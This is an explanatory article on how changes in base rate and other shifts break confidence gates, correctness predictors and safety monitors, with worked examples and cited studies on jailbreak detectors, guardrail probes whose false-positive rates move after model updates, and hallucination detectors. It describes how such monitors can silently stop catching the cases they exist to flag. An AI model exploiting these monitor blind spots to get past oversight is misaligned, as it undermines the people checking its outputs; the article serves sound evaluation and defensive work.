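# How changes in base rate break correctness predictors and confidence gates, and which metrics hide the failure

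## What a gate does, and what a change in base rate does to it

A gate is a rule that decides whether an AI system's output goes through by comparing a score with a threshold. It accepts the output if the score is on the required side of the threshold, and otherwise withholds it or hands the case to a person or a stronger model. Chatbots that decline to answer when unsure use gates, as do filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that raise an alarm about an AI agent's actions. The score may be the model's own confidence or come from a correctness predictor, a separate model that estimates whether an answer is right.

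Developers choose the threshold on a calibration set, which contains cases whose right answers they already know. The base rate, or prevalence, π, is the share of these cases that the model answers correctly or, for a monitor, the share of events that are harmful. The base rate is often different in real use. A model that answers half of its calibration questions correctly may get nine in ten of its users' questions right, or two in ten. The same threshold then lets through a very different proportion of errors, but several common measures of the gate's quality do not change.

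### Scores, thresholds and the price of a wrong answer

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, built a gate of this kind for a model that answers a question by picking out a span of text from a passage. The system answered if its confidence reached the threshold and abstained otherwise. The simplest confidence score was the probability that the model assigned to its top answer. Another came from a correctness predictor, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of the test questions came from the dataset the model had trained on, and half from an unfamiliar one. At the threshold where 80% of accepted answers were correct, the system answered 48% of the questions using the model's own probability and 56% using the predictor. The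 model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a gate that relied on its probabilities did not abstain on enough of them.

The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer, and c for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so answering is better than abstaining when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p exceeds 1 − c. This is Chow's rule (Chow, 1957, 1970). With c = 0.2, the gate should accept an answer only if its probability of being correct is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that the rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. In this example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96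 lead to the same decision.

Chow's rule uses the probability that an answer is right, which is harder to know after the base rate changes. A score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right only in a population like the one used to check the score's calibration.

The field's current vocabulary owes much to El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). Selective classification, or selective prediction, is prediction with the option to abstain. Its coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and its selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which for right-or-wrong answers is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a user who names a tolerable error rate, say 2%, and wants the system to answer as many cases as it can within that limit. *Optimal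 strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model and contrasts it with Chow's cost-based model. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that the best rule under a target error rate is not always Chow's rule. The cost-based model penalizes each error and each abstention, whereas a rule can sometimes meet a target error rate without separating likely-correct answers from likely errors at all.

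### One table behind all the metrics

The gate accepts or rejects each answer, which is either correct or incorrect, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows each outcome as a share of all cases, with correct answers as the positive class.

| | Answer correct (share π) | Answer wrong (share 1 − π) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts | π × TPR | (1 − π) × FPR |
| Gate withholds | π × (1 − TPR) | (1 − π) × (1 − FPR) |

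The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the gate accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Each is calculated from a single column of the table, so neither depends on how the cases divide between the columns. The same is true of any metric built from these two rates alone, such as Youden's J, which is TPR − FPR, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, or (J + 1)/2.

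AUROC covers all thresholds by measuring the area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

The remaining metrics mix the columns, and so they involve π:

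- Coverage is the sum of the top row.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: the top-left cell divided by the top row.
- Selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or 1 minus precision.
- Joint risk is the top-right cell by itself, the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong.
- The gate's accuracy is the share of its decisions that are right: correct answers accepted plus wrong answers withheld.

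The gate's accuracy is easy to confuse with π, the accuracy of the model behind it, and selective risk is easy to confuse with joint risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two risks by who needs each one. Selective risk is the probability that an accepted diagnosis is wrong, which matters to a patient whose diagnosis has already passed the gate. Someone judging the whole system needs the joint risk, which is how often a case that enters the system ends in an undetected error. Traub and colleagues call this generalized risk.

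A monitor or safety filter flags the cases above its threshold, and its positive class is usually the harmful one. The same table applies with the labels exchanged, so precision becomes the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

### One gate at three base rates

The gate in this example has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, so it accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It receives 1,000 answers from each of three models in turn. The first model is right 50% of the time, the second 90% and the third 20%.

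| | π = 50% | π = 90% | π = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 400 of 500 | 720 of 900 | 160 of 200 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 of 500 | 20 of 100 | 160 of 800 |
| Coverage | 50% | 74% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 97.3% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 20% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Joint risk | 10% | 2% | 16% |
| Gate's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Youden's J | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Odds make the pattern plain. Dividing the top-left cell by the top-right one gives

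odds that an accepted answer is correct = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR.

Here TPR/FPR is 4, so the odds that an accepted answer is correct are 4 times the odds before gating. Even odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Odds of 9 to 1 become 36 to 1, or about 97%. Odds of 1 to 4 become even, so a user who sees only accepted answers gets a wrong one half the time.

The gate's accuracy stays at 80% throughout only because its TPR and FPR add up to 1. Accuracy equals (1 − FPR) + π × (TPR + FPR − 1), so the second term here is zero and the base rate π has no effect. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.4, accuracy would fall from 87% at a base rate of 90% to 66% at 20%. Still, a developer who watched only accuracy in the main example would see a steady 80% while selective risk rose from 2.7% to 50%.

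A published detector shows the same effect. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to score its answers to ARC, a set of school science questions, and flags the answers that look wrong. At one threshold it flags 56.9% of the wrong answers and 29.7% of the correct ones, and 85.2% of the flagged answers are wrong (the detector's precision). Its AUROC is only 0.69, but its precision is high because wrong answers outnumber correct ones three to one in these data, as the paper explains. Flagging every answer would already give a precision of 75%. If the detector flagged wrong and correct answers at the same rates as before, its precision would be 66% with equal numbers of each, and 39% if correct answers outnumbered wrong ones three to one.

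### Targets that a rule can meet without looking

A constant rule accepts every answer or abstains on every question, regardless of the input. At a base rate of 90%, always accepting produces accepted answers that are 90% correct. If a developer's target is for 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the gate in the example meets it with 97.3%, but so does always accepting, which is the same as having no gate. Under the bounded-improvement model, always accepting is better than using the gate, because it meets the target at full coverage while the gate answers only 74% of the questions. That conclusion is sound if the user needs only 90% of accepted answers to be correct. But meeting the target is no evidence that the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

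A degenerate metric is a metric or pass mark that a constant rule can satisfy on the data at hand. The same target may be a real test on other data. The example gate multiplies the odds by 4, so it reaches 90% precision (odds of 9 to 1) once the base rate is above about 69% (odds of 2.25 to 1). Below 69%, both the gate and a rule that always accepts miss the 90% target. Between 69% and 90%, only the gate meets it. From 90% upwards, always accepting meets it too, so the target is degenerate.

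Always abstaining also scores well on some metrics. El-Yaniv and Wiener observe that a system can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every input. Its joint risk is then also zero. At a base rate of 20%, a rule that withholds every answer makes the right decision 80% of the time, the same accuracy as the example gate.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, can also be trivial. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a model that outputs the base rate for every input. If 90% of answers are correct and each one gets a score of 0.9, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't rank the answers because they are all the same.

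F1, a popular measure of detection quality, is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, and it depends heavily on the base rate. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned thresholds for detecting hallucinations (fabricated content) in one subject domain and applied them in others. Hallucinations made up 93% of the scientific samples and 2.5% of the commonsense ones. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations scored an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in other such domains and 0.06 on commonsense questions. A rule that flags every answer would score 0.96 on the scientific samples and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. The change in base rate alone can therefore account for most of the apparent drop in transfer, and *HalluScan* itself attributes the pattern mainly to class frequency.

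J and AUROC do not have this weakness. A constant rule has a J of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5 at every base rate, so a gate can pass a threshold above those values only if it separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree. But neither metric measures the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The example gate has a J of 0.6 whether that share is 3% or half. Traub and colleagues make the related complaint that AUROC, computed on whether answers are correct, does not account for how good the underlying classifier is.

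Chow's costs bring the base rate back in without letting a constant rule pass unnoticed. With c = 0.2, the average cost per question is the joint risk plus 0.2 for every question withheld:

| Average cost per question | π = 50% | π = 90% | π = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example gate | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.296 |
| Always accept | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Always abstain | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At a base rate of 90%, the gate is worth using, which the 90% target could not show. At 50%, it scores the same as never answering, because its accepted answers are 80% correct, exactly the break-even point for this penalty on wrong answers. At 20%, it scores worse than never answering. The gate itself is the same in every column, and its J would not reveal the decline.

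### When TPR and FPR really do stay fixed

The arithmetic above changes π and holds the two rates fixed, which is valid under label shift. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines label shift as a change in class proportions that leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged. In the paper's example, more patients have a disease during a pandemic, but symptoms are distributed as before among both the sick and the healthy. A patient with a given set of symptoms is therefore more likely to have the disease than before the pandemic.

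For a gate, the input x is everything the score depends on: the question, the answer and perhaps the model's activations. The class y is whether the answer is correct. TPR is the probability that the score reaches the threshold given that the answer is correct. It equals the average, over inputs that come with correct answers, of the probability that each input's score reaches the threshold. The scoring method has not changed, and under label shift the distribution of those inputs has not changed either, so TPR stays the same. The same argument applies to FPR, with wrong answers in place of correct ones. Because the argument holds at every threshold, the ROC curve does not change, and neither do J and AUROC. Precision and selective risk do change, because their formulas contain π.

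*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the rates estimated on training data remain good estimates under this kind of shift, which allows some methods to estimate a new base rate from unlabelled data. The true rates stay fixed, but measured rates can still differ a little between datasets because of sampling error. An estimated FPR of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.02 when it is based on 500 wrong answers, and about 0.04 when it is based on 100.

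Other changes do alter the rates. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) compares the main types. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each class given a particular input stays the same. In concept shift, that probability changes. For a gate, this changes what the score means. If a fact goes out of date, for example, the model may give the same answer with the same confidence, but the answer is now wrong.

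Label shift also changes the probability that an answer with a given score is right, but it multiplies the odds at every score by the same factor. In the running example, an answer with an 80% chance of being right at a base rate of 50% has a 50% chance at a base rate of 20%. Because the factor is the same at every score, the scores keep their order of probability under label shift, but concept shift can change that order.

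Covariate shift can make a threshold unreliable even when the base rate stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) discusses detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Developers usually set such a detector's threshold on harmless prompts so that it flags no more than a chosen fraction of them. Curated instructions can be quite different from what people type into chatbots, and when the harmless prompts change, the same threshold may flag a different fraction. Correcting for the number of jailbreaks would not help, because the change is within the harmless class.

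### Why correctness strains the assumption

An older dispute about ROC curves helps in judging whether label shift is a reasonable assumption when the class is "the model got this right". *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) answers critics who doubted that TPR and FPR stay the same when class proportions change. It argues that this depends on whether the class causes the features or the features determine the class. An infection, for example, causes fever and coughing, and an under-heated element in a factory causes uneven coatings on fluorescent tubes. As the infection spreads or the heating elements age, there are more positive cases of the same kind, so TPR and FPR can stay the same. The critics' own example was a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and nothing else is scheduled. Fawcett and Flach concede that when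 the features determine the class in this way, a change in the base rate would probably change TPR and FPR.

Correctness looks much more like golf than like influenza, because the question and the model's ability determine whether the answer is right. When the share of right answers falls from one dataset to another, harder questions are a likely reason. Fawcett and Flach caution that the rates may move even where the class causes the features. In mobile phone fraud, honest customers and fraudsters each consist of subgroups that behave differently, and the rates may move if some subgroups grow faster than others, just as they may when the mix of easy and hard questions changes.

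Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions correctly, and a gate accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. On hard questions, the model is right 20% of the time, and the gate accepts 50% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. A calibration set with equal numbers of easy and hard questions has a base rate of 55%, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.13. If 90% of the questions are easy instead, the base rate rises to 83%, TPR rises to 0.89, and FPR nearly doubles to 0.26. Someone who assumed label shift and adjusted only the base rate would expect 3.2% of accepted answers to be wrong, but the true figure is 5.6%. The estimate is too low because the new mix of questions changes TPR and FPR as well as the base rate, even though the model and gate perform as before on each type of question.

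There is now fairly direct evidence on whether real confidence signals behave this way. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks and defined a problem's difficulty for a given model as the share of other models in a group of eight that failed it. They then kept only the problems that the given model had answered correctly. Even among these, the model's uncertainty tended to rise with difficulty, so right answers do not all look alike. The average rank correlation with difficulty was 0.49 for inconsistency across seven rewordings of a problem, 0.44 for semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meaning of repeated answers varies, and 0.54 for the length of the solution.

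In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly solved a complex-number problem that three-quarters of the models failed. Given seven rewordings, it produced the correct option twice, a wrong option three times and no readable answer twice. A gate that accepts only consistent answers would withhold this correct one. On a harder dataset, more of the correct answers will be inconsistent in this way, so TPR will fall along with π.

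These results are limited as evidence about gates. Difficulty here is relative to the models doing the judging. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings of the problems agreed closely on one benchmark (0.85) but only moderately on the other (0.52). They also did not measure how TPR changes between datasets, so it has to be inferred. The link with difficulty also depends on the signal. Mean token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next word or word fragment, had a correlation of only 0.14 with difficulty among correct answers. A gate built on entropy might come closer to label shift, though entropy is also a weaker guide to difficulty over the full set of problems. For the stronger signals, the assumption that right answers look the same on easy and hard material is hard to defend.

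Labelled data from the new setting can expose the problem, because the true AUROC does not depend on π. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on the activity of individual neurons inside language models and tested each detector in its own subject domain and in five others. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The models may well hallucinate more often in some domains than in others, but that cannot explain a drop of 0.22. The neurons separated sound answers from fabricated ones less well outside the detector's training domain, and no choice of threshold can restore the lost separation.

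## A threshold set on balanced data and used on imbalanced data: the video readiness probe

A score can still rank cases well on a new dataset even when its old threshold has become useless. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) measured the extent of this problem in a gate for video models, and how much a repair helps. The models answer questions about a video while it is still playing. If asked which object a person will pick up, a model may guess confidently from how the scene looks before the person's hand has moved. The gate should hold back the answer until the relevant footage has arrived.

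The score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. This probe is a logistic regression, and the video model stays unchanged. The probe estimates whether the video shown so far, usually a 16-second window, contains the evidence for the question. The labels come from timestamps marking where the evidence appears, so they don't depend on the model's answer. Readiness is therefore different from correctness. On one dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 0.72 even among questions the model got wrong. In this section, the positive class is "ready", and the base rate π is the share of windows that are ready.

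### A threshold that let nearly everything through

For their hardest test, Ben-Ami and colleagues fitted the probe on 3,059 windows from 693 videos, 68.8% of them ready. They then applied it unchanged to OVO-Bench, a streaming-video benchmark with 3,913 labelled windows from 42 videos, where only 13.06% were ready. The probe kept most of its ability to rank windows, with an AUROC of 0.748 compared with 0.832 for a probe fitted on OVO-Bench itself. But at the old threshold of 0.5, it marked 99.3% of the windows as ready and was only 13.8% accurate. The best threshold for the new data would have given 86.8% accuracy.

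The change in base rate can't fully explain why refitting the threshold helped on OVO-Bench, although Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute the benefit entirely to it. A logistic regression's average score on its training data normally equals the share of positives there, in this case about 0.69. Under label shift, the average would be lower on OVO-Bench, because low-scoring windows are more common in it. Instead it rose to 0.94. The reported accuracy and the share of windows marked ready also imply a TPR of almost 100% and an FPR of about 99%. Scores had evidently risen within the not-ready class. Because most OVO-Bench windows were not ready, this error lowered accuracy severely. On another dataset, where most windows were ready, the same fault looked minor, with an accuracy of 67.4% at the old threshold and 72.7% at a better one.

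### What eight labelled videos repair

To estimate how much labelling the repair needs, Ben-Ami and colleagues kept the probe unchanged and refitted only the threshold on eight labelled videos from the new dataset. They measured accuracy on the remaining videos and repeated the process 200 times, drawing eight videos each time. OVO-Bench has about 93 labelled windows per video, so eight videos supply roughly 750 labels.

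They compared two ways of refitting. One was a reduced form of Platt scaling, which adds the same constant to the log-odds of every score so that the resulting probabilities fit the labels. It then uses a threshold of 0.5. The other chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four datasets.

| | Base rate | Old threshold | Refitted by J | Refitted by Platt | Best threshold | Always "not ready" |
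|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.06 | 13.77 | 69.55 | 86.48 | 86.81 | 86.94 |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.33 | 57.64 | 64.56 | 72.77 | 73.11 | 72.67 |
| NExT-GQA | 19.68 | 67.44 | 65.15 | 80.06 | 80.62 | 80.32 |
| ActivityNet | 18.50 | 47.15 | 59.82 | 80.99 | 81.51 | 81.50 |

These four come from a set of twelve evaluations. In seven of the twelve, between 13% and 29% of the windows were ready. The old threshold was on average 23.3 points less accurate than the best threshold in those seven, and refitting it on eight labelled videos recovered 92.7% of the difference. In the other five, exactly half the windows were ready, and the old threshold was only 0.8 points less accurate than the best. Refitting on eight videos slightly lowered accuracy there. A threshold estimated from a small sample will be somewhat off, and when the old threshold is already within a point of the best,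 that sampling error loses more accuracy than the correction gains.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a very different score. It tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for questions about a piece of text, as a detector of failures such as sycophancy and jailbreaks. Choosing the threshold on ten labelled items raised the median F1 across benchmarks from 0.706 to 0.793. Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks on which Jev ranked cases well but gave scores that were too low. On the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, the default threshold of 0.5 already worked, and refitting on ten items lowered F1 by 0.025.

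Ben-Ami and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't tell which situation applies without knowing the new base rate. The labels collected for refitting give an estimate of that rate, so the developer can wait for them before deciding. The estimate will be rough, because there are only eight videos and windows from the same video resemble one another. The next section covers correction methods that need no labels from the new setting. Ben-Ami and colleagues doubt that one common kind would work here, because it relies on the share of cases marked positive at the old threshold, and that share was close to 100%.

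### Why accuracy hides a good ranking

After Platt refitting, the probe was still less accurate than a constant "not ready" rule on three of the four datasets (last column of the table). Across all seven evaluations with a low base rate, even the best threshold beat the constant rule by at most 2.8 points, and on OVO-Bench it was 0.13 points less accurate. A truly optimal threshold can't do worse than the constant rule, because setting the threshold above every score produces that same rule. The OVO-Bench deficit, five windows in 3,913, presumably comes from how the search for the best threshold was set up.

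The narrow margin follows from what accuracy rewards. Take a window with score s, and let the likelihood ratio LR(s) be how common that score is among ready windows divided by how common it is among not-ready ones. The odds that the window is ready are

π/(1 − π) × LR(s).

Accuracy penalizes both kinds of error equally, so marking the window as ready improves expected accuracy only if these odds are above 1, which means

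LR(s) > (1 − π)/π.

With half of the windows ready, the right-hand side is 1, and any score more typical of ready windows than of not-ready ones is reason enough to mark a window as ready. At OVO-Bench's base rate it is 0.8694/0.1306, or about 6.7. A score that is five times as common among ready windows is strong evidence, but "not ready" is still the better guess. For a whole threshold rule, the gain in accuracy over always saying "not ready" is

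π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR,

so the rule beats the constant only if its TPR is more than 6.7 times its FPR.

An idealized example shows how little a threshold can improve on a constant rule when few windows are ready. Suppose the scores of ready and not-ready windows follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.75. When half of the windows are ready, the best threshold is right 68% of the time, 18 points better than a constant rule. When 13.06% are ready, the best threshold marks only 1.4% of windows as ready and is a quarter of a point better than a constant rule. The curves are the same in both cases, so the AUROC is still 0.75.

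The example also explains the gap between the two refitting methods. With bell curves like these, J is highest where the likelihood ratio equals 1, so neither the J threshold nor its accuracy of about 68% depends on the base rate. That accuracy is close to the 69.6% that Ben-Ami and colleagues measured on OVO-Bench. Platt refitting, which targets the threshold that maximises accuracy, scored 17 points higher on that benchmark. On NExT-GQA, refitting by J was worse than keeping the old threshold.

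Even so, Platt refitting isn't necessarily the better choice for a working system. In the bell-curve example, the J threshold finds 68% of the ready windows. The threshold with the best accuracy finds only 6%, so an assistant using it would stay silent through nearly all the moments when it could answer. If missing a ready window is r times as bad as marking one ready too early, the condition for marking a window ready becomes LR(s) > (1 − π)/(rπ). At OVO-Bench's base rate, J gives the right threshold when r is about 6.7, and maximizing accuracy gives the right one when r is 1.

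A system can also use the ranking without any threshold. In another experiment, Ben-Ami and colleagues let the video model answer from whichever window had the highest readiness score by a fixed deadline. On a set of ActivityNet questions where 18.5% of windows were ready, the model answered 64.7% correctly this way, compared with 54.0% when it chose the window by its own confidence and 35.8% when it answered at the end of the video. On windows with this base rate, the best threshold in the table beats the constant rule by 0.01 points. The comparison slightly favors the probe, because the selection experiment used one fitted on other videos from the same dataset. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee better answers. A probe transferred to Fine-grained Action kept an AUROC of 0.738 but produced none of the nine-point gain possible with perfect knowledge of the evidence.

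### Thresholds that fail while the base rate stays the same

The upward drift of the scores on OVO-Bench suggests that some threshold failures have little to do with the base rate, and studies that hold the test cases fixed confirm it. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) studied an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally offers its user a hint of one to three words. At each pause, a gate determines whether the assistant speaks. They ran six gate models on the same 28,058 pauses. A language model had labeled 11.96% of these pauses as needing a hint. Keeping false alarms to 2% of the pauses that needed no hint required a threshold of 0.205 for one gate and 0.725 for another, a difference the base rate can't explain because every gate was tested on the same pauses.

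Two gates of similar quality can need very different thresholds. To stay within the 2% limit on false alarms, a gate built on Llama-3.2-1B needed a threshold of 0.68, and one built on Gemma-3-1B needed 0.355. Running the Llama gate at the Gemma threshold would have raised its false alarms to about 10%. In the worst swap that Talukder and Haque tried, a gate lost 28 F1 points at another model's threshold. Refitting was effective here. Thresholds chosen on separate conversations with a similar base rate scored an average of only 0.16 F1 points lower than thresholds chosen on the test data.

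This gate also shows that a strong score can meet the likelihood-ratio condition at a low base rate. At a base rate of 11.96%, TPR must be more than 7.4 times FPR. The Llama gate had a TPR of 83.9% and an FPR of 3.5% at its chosen threshold, a ratio of 24. Its accuracy works out to 95%, against 88% for never speaking. OVO-Bench has almost the same base rate, so the difference in results comes from how well the scores separate the classes.

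A threshold can fail when the language model is updated, even if nobody replaces the gate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, examined probes that flag harmful prompts from a language model's activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model and ran the same prompts again. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC stay the same while more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. This needs no new labels, because the false-positive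 rate depends only on harmless cases and the developer already has some.

A new subject or style of writing can shift scores too. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a probe between 20 domains and reports an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median false positive rate of 7% in the others, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, the threshold with the highest J ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 for a single model, depending on the style of language. J doesn't depend on the base rate, so differences in the share of correct statements can't explain this range, although sampling error may account for some of it.

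One response is to convert scores to a common scale before applying a threshold. *BeliefRAG* (Pu, 2026) did this for a system that searches for documents and has to decide when it has found enough to answer. The raw score's median varied by 0.352 across six question sets. A logistic calibrator fitted on 300 questions from one set and applied to all six cut the variation to 0.048. This is weaker evidence that scores mean the same thing across sets than it appears, because the calibrator's published coefficients confine its output to between about 0.41 and 0.79. That narrow range would have brought the medians closer together even if a given score still meant different things on different sets. The medians of well-calibrated scores should also differ if some sets are easier than others. When the evidence came from web snippets instead of Wikipedia, the score's average AUROC fell from 0.775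 to 0.651, so the score had also become worse at ranking.

Pu also checked how often each gate fires, since a gate that fires almost never or almost always contributes little. The gate for answering fired in 67.7% of the states the system reached. A second gate, for conflicting evidence, fired in 72% of cases with planted false evidence and 8% of ordinary ones. A plausible firing rate doesn't prove that a gate fires on the right cases, but an extreme rate can reveal a problem without any labels. On OVO-Bench, the readiness probe's 99.3% firing rate would have been visible before anyone labelled the windows.

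## Correcting scores for a new base rate: choosing between a model's memory and a retrieved document

Refitting a threshold requires labelled cases from the new setting. Under label shift, a developer who knows the new base rate can correct the scores without them, because the change in π moves the log-odds of every score by the same amount. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes this correction and a way to apply it when the new base rate is unknown. Its opening example is a medical study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on that study will overstate the risk in a population where the disease is rarer.

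### The correction

Let p be the probability that an answer with score s is right, calibrated at the old base rate. By Bayes' rule, its odds are

p/(1 − p) = π_old/(1 − π_old) × LR(s),

where LR(s) is the likelihood ratio from the previous section, with right answers as the positive class. Label shift leaves LR(s) unchanged, so the corrected probability p′ satisfies the same equation with π_new in place of π_old. Dividing one equation by the other cancels LR(s). Taking logarithms then gives

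logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old),

where logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

A score of 0.70, calibrated at a base rate of 50%, corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. If the base rate falls to 20%, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/4, so the answer's odds become 7 to 12, a probability of about 0.37. Moving the threshold has the same effect as correcting the scores. To accept only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right at the new base rate, a gate would need a threshold of 0.94 on the uncorrected scores. With more than two classes, Saerens and colleagues multiply each class's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescale the results to sum to one.

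Neural networks for three medical datasets were trained on balanced samples and tested on samples where 20% of cases belonged to the smaller class. Correcting their scores with the true base rate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. Always predicting the larger class would score 80%, so only the breast cancer classifier beat that rule. The diabetes and liver networks fell short because their probabilities had errors that correcting for the base rate can't fix.

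### A base rate for retrieved documents

Many chatbots search for documents and use them to answer questions, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The retrieved text, or context, may contradict what the model learned in training, and either can be wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, asked a model who wrote *The Double Helix* and gave it a context that named Vladimir Lenin. The model answered "Vladimir Lenin", although it could name James Watson when asked to state what it knew.

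Pham Van and Tran treat the choice between context and memory as a base-rate problem. The positive class is "the context's answer is right", and π is the share of contexts with an answer whose answer is right. A system gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores zero for abstaining. It should therefore answer only when its best candidate has more than a 50% chance of being right, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.5.

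If a method ignores π, the share of contexts that are right, its expected score (the percentage of answers right minus the percentage wrong) changes linearly with π, from its score on wrong contexts to its score on right ones. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B, a plain reader that mostly follows the context scored 70.5 on right contexts and −63.9 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, a method that gives more weight to memory, scored 40.1 and −8.4. The plain reader therefore has the higher expected score when more than about 65% of contexts are right, and Astute RAG does when fewer are.

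Disagreement between a model's memory and a retrieved document does not show which one to trust. AdaCAD, another method in the comparison, strengthens the context's influence in proportion to how much the context changes the model's next-word probabilities. When the context was wrong, the average weight of this adjustment was 0.345 on questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly from memory and 0.343 on questions it got wrong. In the 267 cases where the context was wrong but Llama knew the answer, AdaCAD answered incorrectly 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the plain reader.

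### How the selector uses π

Pham Van and Tran's system first has the language model write short notes about the question from memory. It repeats this six times and counts how often each note appears, since learned facts tend to appear every time and guesses only sometimes. A small network estimates the probability that each note is true. The language model then receives the question, the context and the notes, which are worded to reflect those probabilities. It outputs the information from the context, the information from its own memory and a conclusion.

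The candidates are these three answers and the plain reader's answer. The selector, a correctness predictor made of many small decision trees, estimates each candidate's chance of being right. Pham Van and Tran trained it on data they describe as having one right context in four. The user states π, and the selector adds logit(π) − logit(0.25) to the log-odds of every candidate that comes from the context. It then outputs the most probable candidate, or abstains if none exceeds 50%. In an earlier version, the selector had to learn the effect of π from examples, and changing π did almost nothing on data unlike the training set.

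Suppose the context's answer has a probability of 0.40 and the answer from memory has 0.55. If 25% of contexts are right (π = 0.25), the correction is zero and the model uses the answer from memory. If the user states that 75% of contexts are right, the odds of the context's answer rise ninefold, which raises its probability to 0.86, and the model uses that answer instead.

Proposition 5 of the paper states that if a selector is calibrated at 0.25 and deployment differs from training only in π, the corrected probability is exact and the selector is the best possible rule. The example shows that the second claim is too strong. The two answers differ, so at most one is right, yet their probabilities are now 0.86 and 0.55. The answer from memory should have fallen to 0.14 or less. Pham Van and Tran acknowledge in an appendix that the correction is exact only for candidates from the context,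 and that at high π the system keeps answers from memory more often than it should.

The old base rate must also be right, because an error in it shifts every corrected score by the same amount in log-odds. The paper's definition of π excludes contexts that give no answer, and a quarter of the contexts in its main training data have had the answer removed. By that definition, the share of right contexts in those data is at least a third.

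### Where the correction worked

The main tests use GRACE, a benchmark that Pham Van and Tran built from facts in Wikidata. Each question comes with four versions of its context: one correct, one with the answer removed, one with the answer replaced by a wrong one, and one with both the right and the wrong answer. At π = 0.25, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best competing method scored 29.4 and 27.5.

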